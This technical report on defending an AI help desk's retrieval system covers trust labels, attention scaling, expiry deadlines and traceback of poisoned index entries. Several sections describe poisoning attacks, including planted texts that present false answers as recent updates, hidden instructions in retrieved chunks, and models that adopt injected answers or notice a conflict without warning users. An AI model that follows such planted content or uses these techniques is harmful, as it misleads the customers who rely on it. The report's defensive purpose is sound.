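The firm deliberately lets some doubtful chunks reach the model, such as forum posts in the help desk's troubleshooting answers. To make the model rely less on one of these posts, the firm can put a trust label beside it, such as "unverified customer post". It can also train the model on examples that show how to use such labels. If the firm runs the model itself, it can scale down the chunk's attention weights, which determine how much each word in the prompt influences the answer.

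Labelling text as untrustworthy is the easiest of these methods because it only changes the prompt and works with any model. In most published tests, though, labels changed answers only slightly.

### How far an answer should move

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, use probability theory to work out how much weight a source deserves. Suppose a question has four options, and a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If an option is correct, the source names it with probability r. If it is wrong, the source names it with probability (1 − r)/3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the named option by the ratio of these two probabilities. The log-odds of an option with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), using natural logarithms, so they should shift by

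log(3r/(1 − r))

At r = 25%, the source is only guessing and the shift is zero. At 70%, the shift is about 1.95, which raises an option's probability from 50% to 87.5%. Below 25%, the shift is negative, because a recommendation from a source that does worse than guessing is evidence against the option it recommends.

By this standard, a weak source can still deserve some weight. If a forum's posts are right 40% of the time, a post there should double the odds of the answer it gives. But the formula assumes that wrong answers are random, and an attacker chooses which wrong answer to plant. A post planted to mislead customers should not raise the odds of its answer.

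### Stated accuracies and warnings in small models

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues compared this standard with the behaviour of two small open models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They took 200 multiple-choice exam questions for each model and picked one option per question as the target, whether or not it was correct. Each model reasoned and answered at least 200 times per question, with and without a hint. The hint said that a predictor with a stated accuracy had chosen the target. The table shows the average shift in the target's log-odds.

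| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Minus infinity | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |

Even when the prompt said that the predictor was never right, Gemma chose the target in 73% of its answers and Qwen in 79%, compared with 49% for each without a hint. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift towards the target by 5.89, but it increased Qwen's by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Qwen's shift was about right for a source that is correct 95% of the time, but it was nearly as large for much less accurate sources.

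The models did respond to a direct denial. When a professor said that the answer was *not* the target, the log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A label that states the consequence, such as "do not use this post for refund periods", may therefore work better than a reliability score.

Guo and colleagues also tested an explicit warning. They placed the hint inside a mock excerpt from an outside question-and-answer page and attributed it to a professor or to the user's dog. Nearly all the suggested answers were wrong. In some runs, they added a sentence before the excerpt, labelling it untrusted and telling the model not to rely on its answer or follow its instructions.

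| Model and source | Shift without warning | Shift with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, professor | 3.60 | 2.06 |
| Gemma, dog | 3.18 | 1.63 |
| Qwen, professor | 3.67 | 1.71 |
| Qwen, dog | 2.01 | 0.99 |

The warning roughly halved the shifts, but those that remained still multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by between 2.7 and 7.8. That is too much weight for an excerpt the model has been told to disregard. By the formula, it would be appropriate for sources that are correct 47% to 72% of the time.

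Training that rewards agreement with users could produce this behaviour. If training gives a reward R for choosing the hinted answer and applies a penalty of weight β for departing from the original model, the best strategy is to add R/β to the hinted answer's log-odds, regardless of the source's accuracy. When Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model this way on an artificial task, it began to follow a source that carried no information. They do not claim that this explains how Qwen or Gemma behave, because they could not examine those models' training.

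These tests used very small models, multiple-choice questions and suggestions without supporting evidence. A help desk would probably use a larger model and give it whole passages.

### Labels on search results in larger models

Larger models are not clearly better at weighing sources. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model the answer a named news site had given and asked again. How much a model changed its answer barely depended on the site's reliability, with a correlation of about 0.03 both overall and for GPT-5. Newer and larger models were better at keeping answers that were already correct, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

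Those prompts named each site without rating it, so a model might not have been able to distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site first, the ratings correlated with established ones at 0.41. The models' changes correlated with their own ratings at only 0.46. A trust label can supply a missing rating, but the model may still give it too little weight.

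In September 2026, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues) tested labels directly. Agents answered factual questions by searching the web, and the researchers rewrote the search results to contain a plausible wrong answer. They also attached reliability labels and told the agents to consider them. The table shows how often six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-4-31B, gave the wrong answer after it had appeared in their results.

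| Label | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| "Low" | 70.3% |
| "High" | 74.9% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% |
| 0.50 | 71.8% |
| 0.95 | 73.7% |

Labelling text "Low" rather than "High" reduced the rate of wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, preventing about one wrong answer in 15. The reduction ranged from less than one point for GPT-5.4-mini to more than seven for GPT-OSS-20B. Naming the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X made even less difference, with average wrong-answer rates between 71.1% and 72.4%.

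This was a hard test for labels, because the agents often had no correct passage to use instead. A label may help more when the policy page is in the same prompt. But a general instruction to check conflicting results with further searches did as well as the "Low" label, cutting the rate to 70.0% without reducing accuracy when the results were correct. Telling agents to compare results with what they already knew cut the rate further, to 67.6%, but lowered accuracy on correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

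Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, but without labels. These models adopted about half the wrong answers. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the wrong answer 33–40% of the time. A help desk's model usually wouldn't know the correct answer without searching.

Even when a model detects a problem, its answer may not warn the user. Across the search tests and similar tests with a code tool, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning. For one Gemini model, 63% of the available reasoning summaries for such searches mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user.

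### Repetition can outweigh the source

In *Whose Facts Win?* (January 2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert studied what happens when sources disagree within one prompt. They gave 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables that differed on one fact. The fact concerned a fictional person, place or organisation, so the models could not answer from memory. The researchers attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer.

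The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social-media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. This is better evidence for labelling sources than the search tests, and it suggests that naming the type of source can help a model choose between conflicting chunks.

When the social-media user's table appeared twice, every model switched to favouring it over the government's single table. Repeating the table under the same username moved the probabilities by an average of 30 percentage points, and adding a copy from a second user moved them by 34. When a single copy listed both users as sources, the probabilities moved by only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's table. Repeating the text therefore had a much larger effect than increasing the number of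 people who supported the claim.

At the help desk, five forum posts that promise 90 days could outweigh one policy page even if every label is correct. The software could merge posts that make the same claim into one entry and list the accounts beside it. Merging real posts is harder than merging identical tables because the software has to recognise the same claim in different words. Schuster and colleagues also told the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition, which helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking of sources.

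Training worked better. They trained a copy of a model to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original gave when it was not. The training minimised

0.2 × KL(original without repetition ‖ copy without repetition) + 0.8 × KL(original without repetition ‖ copy with repetition)

where KL measures the difference between two sets of answer probabilities. The first term preserves the original source preferences and the second removes the effect of repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the repetition effect by up to 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. In the same comparison, the original preference for government sources over unattributed text also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

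Schuster and colleagues trained only one small model, Gemma-3-4B. All their tests required models to choose immediately between given answers, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

### Training a model to use labels

Credibility-aware generation, an earlier method, trains a model on the labels themselves. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, developed it after finding that the models of the time made little use of credibility labels in prompts. The training has three steps:

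1. A program takes questions with known answers and labels the retrieved documents or sentences as high, medium or low credibility, based on how well they match the question.
2. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and writes an explanation that takes the labels into account.
3. A smaller model learns to produce these explanations from the question and the labelled text alone.

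The researchers then tested the trained models on 480 news questions for which three quarters of the articles were fake. An ordinary Mistral-7B model answered 20.4% correctly without labels and 31.5% with them. The trained version answered 61.3% correctly. Its training labels had reflected only relevance, so the way it learned to use them also worked for unreliable sources.

The gains depended on the accuracy of the labels. On one set of questions that required several documents, a trained model answered 34.0% correctly with automatic labels and 62.6% with perfect ones. A forged "high credibility" label would also probably mislead a model that has learned to follow labels more than one that hasn't. Labels should therefore come from the provenance record, and the software should remove any imitation labels from the chunk's text.

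Pan and colleagues found that three levels usually worked better than scores from 0 to 9. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the words "Low" and "High" had a larger effect than the numbers 0.10 and 0.95. A few plain categories are probably better than numeric scores in a prompt.

A model can learn to use markers that have no prior meaning. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used one random string to tag reliable statements in training text and another to tag unreliable ones. In later training, the model learned more from new statements with the reliable tag. The tags affected facts stored in the model, so this is only indirect evidence about labels on retrieved chunks.

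Training models to resist unlabelled false content has achieved less so far. Yang and colleagues trained three open models on pairs of answers, one that resisted a false search result and one that repeated it. The model that improved most gave wrong answers 4.7 percentage points less often, but it also became 1.7 points less accurate when the search results were correct.

### Reducing attention to a chunk

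An operator with access to a model's internals can apply a trust score without relying on the model to understand it. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the attention on each document's words by the document's credibility score, then rescales the results so that the total stays the same. If the policy page and the forum post each receive 40% of a model's attention and have scores of 1 and 0.25, the multiplication gives 40% and 10%, which rescaling turns into 64% and 16%.

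CrEst, published in June 2025, estimates the scores from agreement between the retrieved documents. It assumes that an unseen "true" document lies close to most of them in embedding space. If δᵢⱼ is the average squared distance between documents i and j, then document i's squared distance from the true one is

½ × (δᵢⱼ + δᵢₖ − δⱼₖ)

where j and k are two other documents. The credibility score is one divided by this distance. To reduce errors, CrEst averages the scores from several embedding models.

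For models whose internals are closed, CrEst writes "low", "medium" or "high" credibility in the prompt instead. It prompts the model once with the scores from each embedding model and keeps the answer that agrees best with the others. Adila and colleagues tested both versions with three models on four sets of short-answer questions:

| Model and questions | No credibility scores | Words in the prompt | Scaled attention |
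|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 43.0% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 59.7% | 64.3% | 61.4% |
| Gemma 7B, HotpotQA | 26.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 7B, Natural Questions | 42.7% | 73.8% | 45.6% |

Labelling text in words did better than scaling attention in 11 of the 12 combinations. This doesn't prove that labels work better, because the version with labels also benefited from several attempts and a vote.

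Adila and colleagues acknowledge that CrEst can give unreliable documents high scores when they make up more than half of those retrieved. It would also struggle to distinguish the policy page from a copy that changes only the refund period from 30 to 90, since their embeddings would be almost identical. The help desk could avoid both problems by scaling attention according to source class instead of CrEst's scores. Even then, a chunk given little attention could determine the answer if no other chunk mentions a refund period.

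### Doubting a claim and refusing an instruction

A reliability label describes how likely a chunk's statements are to be true. Whether the assistant should obey instructions in the chunk depends instead on who has authority over it. A vendor's manual may be almost perfectly accurate about a product, but the vendor has no right to make the assistant email customer records, so the assistant should refuse any instruction in the manual to do so. It should still pass on instructions meant for the customer, such as how to reset a device.

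In another test, Guo and colleagues attributed the hint to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model. The average shift was much smaller, at about 0.44, but still positive. In some of its written reasoning, the model rejected the hint because of the stated intent. In other cases, it treated the hint as an order and chose the suggested answer.

The warning covered both relying on the quoted excerpts and obeying instructions in them, but the excerpts contained only suggested answers, so the results don't show how well the warning would stop planted commands. Guo and Wei's tests are more relevant because they used hidden instructions, which succeeded in about a quarter of cases even though the prompt told the models not to follow them.

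Software can block an action more easily than it can make a model discount untrustworthy text. A gate like MemLineage's can stop a payment or an email whatever the model decides, but it has no effect on a false sentence in an ordinary answer. The firm should therefore use reliability labels only for claims, and never let a retrieved chunk authorise an action.

### Labelling a chunk or withholding it

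Li and Chen found that showing a model each document's trust score improved its answers, but using the scores to keep false documents out of the prompt improved them more. In this test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered one of their three question sets. It got 28% right with ordinary retrieval, 35% when the prompt also showed the trust scores, and 41% when the system used the scores to choose documents but didn't show them. Doing both raised this to 46%.

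Withholding can also remove useful text. Pan and colleagues compared discarding low-credibility documents with labelling them, using six models without special training. On questions about recent news, discarding gave 10–15 percentage points more correct answers. On the questions with fake articles, labelling did better by 2–12 points. Discarding may have removed some genuine articles there, because each document's credibility was the lower of its ratings for relevance and source. All six models date from 2023, so these margins may not hold for current models.

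The help desk should use only policy pages to answer refund questions, because adding a forum post labelled untrustworthy would only create a risk that the model repeats it. Prompts that tell an agent to ignore superseded facts carry the same risk, since those facts still reach the model.

For troubleshooting, labelling a forum post as untrustworthy lets the assistant use it with some caution. The firm should not rely on the model to warn users, though. The software can print "This answer draws on an unverified customer post" below any reply whose prompt included such a post.

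The firm can test its labels by asking the same questions in three conditions: with a false post labelled as unverified, with the same post labelled as official, and without the post. If the first two conditions produce similar numbers of wrong answers, the label has almost no effect. The difference between the first and third is the number of wrong answers that withholding the post would prevent.

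Guo and colleagues found that the questions on which Qwen most often followed a hint from a friend or a dog were also among those on which it was most vulnerable to the malicious actor. In the fifth of questions most affected by these harmless hints, the malicious hint made the suggested wrong answer 17–19 percentage points more likely, compared with 6 points for a random selection of questions. The firm could use harmless hints to find the topics on which a label gives the least protection.

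## Setting time limits on index entries

A poisoned chunk that passes the checks can be retrieved until somebody notices it. A time limit stops this automatically, and the firm can set two kinds. A visibility deadline applies to content that queries can return before the system has finished checking it. If the check is still running after a set number of seconds or minutes, the system hides the content. An expiry applies to content that has passed its checks. After a set number of weeks or months, the system stops returning the chunk until someone verifies it again.

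### What an expiry saves

Suppose the false refund post matches 20 questions a day and staff discover it after 90 days. Without an expiry, the system retrieves it 20 × 90 = 1,800 times. If the post expires after 30 days and a second check rejects it, the system retrieves it 20 × 30 = 600 times. If a third of retrievals lead to a wrong answer, the firm gives 200 wrong answers instead of 600. The expiry makes no difference if staff would have found the post within 30 days.

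The saving depends on the second check. If each check after the first catches the post with probability c, the expected number of retrievals over the 90 days is

600 × (1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)²)

This gives 600 when c is 1, 1,050 when c is 0.5 and 1,800 when c is 0. Running the same detector on the same text usually gives the same result, so c would be close to 0. The second check needs new information, such as an improved detector, the billing team's current table of figures, or evidence that the forum's moderators have since banned the account.

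The gain is also lost if the crawler finds the post still on the forum on day 31, treats it as new and re-imports it unchecked. To prevent this, the ingestion program can keep a list of expired entries and send any that reappear for review. It should match on either the post number or the text hash, because an attacker could change the hash by editing a word, and a copy posted from another account would have a different post number. These checks would not stop an attacker who writes a new post every month.

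Text derived from a chunk should expire no later than the chunk itself. Otherwise a nightly digest could keep the 90-day claim in use after the chunk has expired, much like the copies that Yang and colleagues found in agent memory.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of long-term expiry against index poisoning, so the savings above are calculated rather than measured. The nearest evidence comes from agent memory, where poisoned entries don't become harmless on their own. In Louck's tests, attacks on undefended memory still succeeded 51–61% of the time after up to eight intervening sessions.

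Evicting entries for reasons other than age doesn't help much by itself either. *Forget to Improve* (2026) studied agents that keep their memory small by evicting the lowest-scoring entries. When the score measured only usefulness, injected entries succeeded about 80% of the time, no better than when the agent kept everything, because the poisoned entries scored as highly useful. When the score also penalised doubtful origin, attacks almost never succeeded, and poison already in memory fell to a fifth of its earlier level within three rounds. That improvement came from the provenance penalty, and the agents evicted entries by score rather than age, so the result is only weak evidence about a 30-day limit.

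### Choosing the limit

A suitable limit depends on how quickly the facts in a source change, how easily strangers can write to it, and what the firm loses if a correct chunk disappears. The help desk might start with these limits, which are judgements that it should adjust with experience:

| Source | Expiry | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Refund and billing policies | 12 months after the last confirmation | The owner gets a warning a month ahead; the page stays in use while a manager follows up |
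| Current vendor manuals | 6 months | The program fetches the manual again and sends any changed text for review |
| Manuals for older product versions | None while the firm supports the version | The firm withdraws them when support ends |
| Forum fixes that an engineer has confirmed | 90 days or the next software release | An engineer tests the fix again |
| Unreviewed forum posts | 30 days | The system hides them |
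| Outage notices | The end of the outage | The system hides them |

Policy pages need different treatment because hiding one can do more harm than leaving it up. If the refund page expired because the billing team was too busy to confirm it, the assistant would have no official answer, and a badly configured system might use the forum instead. But leaving unconfirmed pages up also keeps an insider's altered page in use, so the firm should not let overdue confirmations accumulate.

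The number of reviews per day is the number of entries divided by the time limit in days. With 10,000 forum posts and a 30-day limit, the firm would review about 333 posts a day, taking 11 hours at two minutes each. A 90-day limit would cut this to under four hours, but an undetected poisoned post could stay in use three times as long. The firm could let most posts lapse and review only those that customers have needed, according to the retrieval log. A successful poisoned post would probably be among them, so reviewers should see the relevant policy beside each post.

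Age is a poor guide to whether a text is still correct. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) makes this point about legislation, where a law stays in force, however old, until a recognised event such as a repeal ends or changes it. An age limit could therefore remove an old statute that still applies and keep a recent one that a court has struck down. At the help desk, an eight-year-old article may be the only correct one for a product version that some customers still run.

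De Martim recommends recording both valid time, when a rule has effect, and transaction time, when the official system recorded it. The help desk needs both, plus the date of the last check. If the billing team announces on 1 December that a new refund period starts on 1 January, the December page is newer, but the old page gives the right answer until 1 January.

Expiry is also useful when there is no attacker, because outdated text can mislead a model much as poisoned text does. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. They then gave models an outdated document on questions the models had answered correctly without retrieval. A Llama model switched to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document,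 these rates rose to 66% and 75%.

### Lowering trust gradually

Some designs reduce a trust score with age instead of setting a cut-off. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) does this for skills, the add-on packages that extend what an agent can do:

T(t) = T₀ × e^(−0.01t)

Here T₀ is the score at the last update and t is the number of days since. The score halves about every 69 days, and the system recalculates it after each update. Decay makes sense for software because unmaintained packages accumulate known security flaws. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) applies a similar decay to an agent's memories, on the reasoning that older entries are more likely to be obsolete or corrupted.

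At the help desk, the same formula would favour the attacker. If policy pages start at 0.90 and forum posts at 0.40, a policy page last updated 82 days ago scores below a forum post written today. A poisoned entry would also score highest on the day it arrived. If the firm wants gradual decay, it should measure age from the last verification and never let a policy page fall below a forum post because of age alone.

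### Expiry settings in databases

Database vendors usually call this feature time to live (TTL). Depending on the product and its settings, an entry can still appear in search results after it expires. The table compares Weaviate's *Time to live (TTL)*, Zilliz's *Set Collection TTL* and Google Cloud's *Manage data retention with TTL policies*. Zilliz's document covers a managed version of the Milvus vector database, and Google Cloud's covers Firestore, a general document database.

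| Product | When an expired entry leaves the results | What prevents expiry | What extends an entry's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaviate | When a background job deletes it, or at once if the operator turns on a filter | Nothing gets deleted if the operator hasn't set a schedule for the job | Any update, if the clock counts from the last update |
| Zilliz | At once, with physical removal typically within 24 hours | An empty expiry date, where entries have their own dates | Writing the entry again with a later date or none |
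| Firestore | When a background job deletes it, typically within 24 hours | A missing date, or a value of the wrong type | Changing the date before deletion |

A day's delay would add at most 20 retrievals to the refund post's 600, which is tolerable, but it would make a one-minute deadline useless. Firestore also gives these deletions a lower priority than other work, so the delay may vary.

The settings that extend an entry's life matter more. If the firm counted expiry from Weaviate's last-update time, a weekly crawl that rewrote every forum post would keep any of them from expiring. Weaviate can instead count from a date stored in the entry, which the ingestion program could set to the last successful verification and leave unchanged when it re-imports a page. The ingestion program should also reject any forum post without a date, because entries with an empty date field never expire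 in Zilliz or Firestore.

Qdrant's *Time-Based Sharding* describes another arrangement, storing entries in separate partitions by time. The operator can then archive or delete old data without re-indexing the whole collection. This suits a forum where every entry has the same time limit, but the firm would need to keep policy pages elsewhere.

Before relying on any of these features, the firm can insert a harmless test entry with a short expiry, search for it repeatedly and note when it disappears. If the software removes expired entries from the results after the search, it must fetch extra candidates so that the model still gets enough chunks.

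### A deadline for content awaiting a check

In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, released in October 2026, Xu and colleagues designed a deadline for systems that need new content to be searchable immediately. Each item has a state, which a small separate database records, and every query obeys that state:

1. A new item enters the index as *provisional*, with a deadline T_p. Queries can return it while a checker examines it.
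2. If the item passes and the system saves that result before the deadline, the item becomes *trusted*.
3. If the deadline comes first, a scheduler changes the state to *hidden*. An item never becomes trusted just because time has run out.
4. If a hidden item later passes the check, it goes straight to trusted. It can't become provisional again, so it has only one unchecked period.
5. If someone later finds that a trusted item is malicious, the system changes its state to *revoked*.

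An item must pass both a source check and a content check, because a compromised vendor may still have valid credentials.

The checker may finish just before the deadline but the system may save the result just after it. The protocol goes by the time of saving, so the item is hidden first and becomes trusted a moment later. This prevents a slow checker from extending the unchecked period.

The protocol guarantees that

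E_u ≤ T_p + δ_hide

where E_u, the unvetted exposure, is how long queries can return an item that nobody has approved. The enforcement delay δ_hide is the time between the deadline and the moment when queries stop returning the item. It covers the scheduler starting, the new state being saved and the query system acting on it, and its size depends on the database and its settings. With a deadline of 60 seconds and an enforcement delay of half a second, unchecked content could be visible for at most 60.5 seconds.

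An ordinary expiry field may not give this guarantee. If the same queue handles both checks and expirations, the job that should hide an item waits behind the unfinished checks, so the backlog that makes the deadline necessary also keeps the system from enforcing it on time. When Xu and colleagues created a backlog 50 times as long as the deadline, a shared queue left unchecked items visible for about 50 times the deadline. With a separate scheduler, the items were visible for about one deadline. In a test on Milvus Lite, a small version of Milvus, with a backlog of about five seconds, items stayed visible for five deadlines with the shared queue and one with the separate scheduler.

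The separate scheduler avoids the queue because it only changes one value in each item's record. A database that compares the expiry date with the current time on every query, as Zilliz's does, should also avoid this problem. The firm would still have to write the rules for promoting items and handling late results.

### Results when the checker falls behind

Xu and colleagues tested the protocol on 600 real newsgroup posts covering eight topics, plus six poisoned passages written to match particular questions. They ran the test with five sets of data and a one-second deadline. The checker was slow but always right, so the results measure the effect of timing alone.

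| Policy | Median poisoned retrievals during the backlog | When clean items first became visible |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 49 | At once |
| Check before the item becomes visible | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |
| Visible during the check, no deadline | 34 | Within 3 milliseconds |
| Visible during the check, with a deadline | 7 | Within 3 milliseconds |

The times in the last column come from a matching run on artificial embeddings. When the checker kept up with new arrivals, it finished before the deadline, and the system retrieved poison three times whether or not there was a deadline. The deadline therefore protects against delays in checking, including those an attacker causes by flooding the system with submissions.

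Longer deadlines allowed more poisoned retrievals, from one at 0.15 seconds to 14 at two seconds. Each poisoned retrieval did as much damage as before, with poison replacing 20% of the clean results while it stayed visible. The study did not measure whether any model gave a wrong answer.

The deadline also interrupted access to clean items. In the run on artificial embeddings, all six clean items passed their deadline before the slow checker reached them. Five became available again after a gap, typically 5.3 seconds, and one was still hidden when the test ended. With a slower checker, a customer might see an answer, ask again later and find the source missing.

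For the help desk, checking first is better. At 20 refund questions a day, the chance that a customer asks one during a 6.3-second wait is about 0.15%, so the delay has almost no effect. A deadline is useful when the content is urgent and a check takes hours, such as when a person has to review a customer's outage report. If 20 questions a day matched that report, a one-hour deadline would allow less than one unchecked retrieval on average.

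### When the checker is wrong

Xu and colleagues then replaced the perfect checker with a real detector. It measures how much the two halves of a passage repeat each other and how far the passage is from the ten nearest passages in other sources. They set its threshold on one group of posts and tested it on another.

The detector caught 125 of 128 poisoned passages of the kind it was built for, but only 4 of 64 when the attacker had added natural-looking text to disguise them. It also rejected 65 of 320 clean items, about one in five.

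When the researchers applied these decisions to 300 arriving items, the system wrongly promoted 38 poisoned items to trusted. All 38 were still visible at the end of the test, even with the deadline, because it stops applying once an item becomes trusted. Checking items before making them visible didn't help either, so the zero in the table above holds only for a checker that makes no mistakes. A longer expiry for trusted items would at least force the firm to look at them again.

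The detector wrongly refused 29 clean items, and all of them were missing from the results by the end. A firm that used this detector would need people to review its refusals, and at this error rate the review could take more time than the checking saved.

### False claims of being more current

Expiry assumes that newer text is more likely to be correct, and attackers can exploit that assumption. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants a single text per question. The text describes the true answer as outdated and the false one as current. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues went further with a short history that acknowledges the old answer, explains why it supposedly changed and names authorities that supposedly accept the new one. *KEPo* (2026) similarly uses false updates against systems that retrieve from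 a knowledge graph.

Lu and colleagues compared these methods with PoisonedRAG, using one planted text per question for each attack. The table shows the range of attack success rates across four small models.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a model | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
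| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

On Natural Questions, a planted text ranked first for 90% of questions with PoisonedRAG and 47% with ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded about twice as often or more. A false update can apparently change a model's answer even when a genuine passage ranks above it. The policy page that contradicts the planted text is also less useful, because the planted text already includes an explanation for the contradiction.

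These rates probably overstate the danger to a working system. The models had only four to eight billion parameters, the indexes held between 115 and about 9,000 clean passages instead of millions, and the tests included no defences. Some of the differences between attacks may be due to chance, since each attack ran once and the attacks may not have used the same questions.

Dates attached to a text can have a similar effect. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, put invented publication dates on passages and had seven models rank them by relevance. Every model ranked passages with newer dates higher. The average date of the top ten became up to 4.78 years more recent, and one passage moved 95 places. The models were GPT-4o and others from the same period or earlier, and the larger ones showed less bias.

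A crawl date can mislead a model too, although it records only when a program fetched the page. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) showed models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, with the correct revision date on each. They asked about a day when the newer version was current, and labelled one version as collected on that day and the other as collected the day after. Moving the collection date that matched the day in the question from the newer version to the older one lowered accuracy by 37.6–51.4 percentage points in five open models. Telling the models to ignore collection dates barely helped. The effect was small in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

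If the help desk runs a small open model, the model could mistake an old refund rule on a re-imported page for a current one. The firm needs the crawl date for audits but should leave it out of the prompt, because three of the five open models gave worse answers with a genuine collection date than without one.

Telling a model when a rule stops applying works much better than giving it a date alone. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document with a current date either before or after the rule changed. The dates alone had only a modest effect. When the prompt also stated when the old rule ended, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly for both dates in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The firm should therefore give the model an explicit end date whenever a superseded page has to stay in the index.

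But an attacker can also write an end date, and a model that follows genuine ones so reliably may well follow a forged one. The firm should accept an end date only from the rule's owner, through the metadata. This applies a principle from De Martim's account of legislation, that only a recognised legal act can change a law, however many people write that it has changed. If someone posts on a forum that the refund window is now 90 days, the software should treat the post as a claim, leave the policy page's dates unchanged and alert the billing team. The drawback is that a genuine change won't reach customers through the assistant until the billing team publishes it.

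Personal memory is harder because users change their minds and may not formally announce it. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of assistants that remember preferences, concludes that no fixed rule about recency or provenance can separate a real change from poisoning. Its method, which estimates whether each change is authentic, improved both security and the assistant's ability to learn. However, the study could not reliably show that the method was better than a simple provenance filter against adaptive attackers.

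## Revoking and deleting poisoned entries

An expiry date can remove a bad chunk that nobody has noticed. Once someone has noticed, the firm can act at once. Suppose a customer complains that the assistant promised a 90-day refund period and the firm then refused a refund after 40 days. The response runs in this order:

1. Trace the wrong answer to the chunks behind it.
2. Choose the scope, which could be one post, one account, one ingestion run or the whole forum.
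3. Revoke those entries and confirm that searches no longer return them.
4. Purge the chunks and their embeddings from the live store.
5. Clear the copies in caches, summaries, agent memory and backups.

Revoking comes before purging because staff can undo it if they have picked the wrong chunk. Deletion takes longer and can destroy evidence.

### Tracing the answer to its chunks

The retrieval log is the quickest place to look for the poisoned entry. If the software stores the chunk identifiers with every answer, staff can open the five chunks the model received and find the one with the 90-day figure. But the log doesn't show poisoned chunks that ranked just below the top five. If an attacker planted ten posts, deleting the first five would let the other five take their places.

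Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics, which keeps searching until it has found those too:

1. The program takes the customer's question and the reported wrong answer, and retrieves the top k chunks for that question.
2. It shows a language model the question, the wrong answer and one chunk at a time. The prompt asks whether the chunk tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. The model gives a short explanation and then a yes or no.
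3. The program lists every chunk that got a yes as poisoned and leaves it out of later searches.
4. It searches again, and stops when all of the top k chunks get a no.

With ten planted posts and k set to five, the first two searches would each flag five posts, and the third would return five clean chunks.

The tests covered three datasets and three attacks, with 50 wrong answers for each combination and five planted texts per question. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. Prompting the answering model to identify the chunks it had used was much less reliable, missing 17–33% of the texts from the two PoisonedRAG attacks. When attackers knew the method and added the correct answer to their texts, or a claim that the text would lead to it, RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of the planted texts.

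Some wrong answers are not caused by poisoning. To identify them, Zhang and colleagues remove the flagged chunks and ask the question again. If they get the same wrong answer, they attribute it to the model. At the help desk, a cached answer or a poisoned chunk that was missed could produce the same result, so staff should rule those out first.

Because the prompt tells the model to ignore whether the answer is true, the method depends on honest complaints. If someone reported the correct 30-day answer as wrong, RAGForensics would probably flag the policy page. It would also flag the page if an insider had changed 30 to 90, and deleting the page would leave the assistant with no official answer. A person should confirm the correct answer before deleting anything, and restore the last good version of an altered page from the archive.

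RAGForensics did badly against attacks that make a system refuse to answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by members of the same group, tested it against four such attacks on five datasets. After the clean-up, the attacks still succeeded 55–97% of the time. The researchers attribute this to instructions in the planted texts misleading the judging model.

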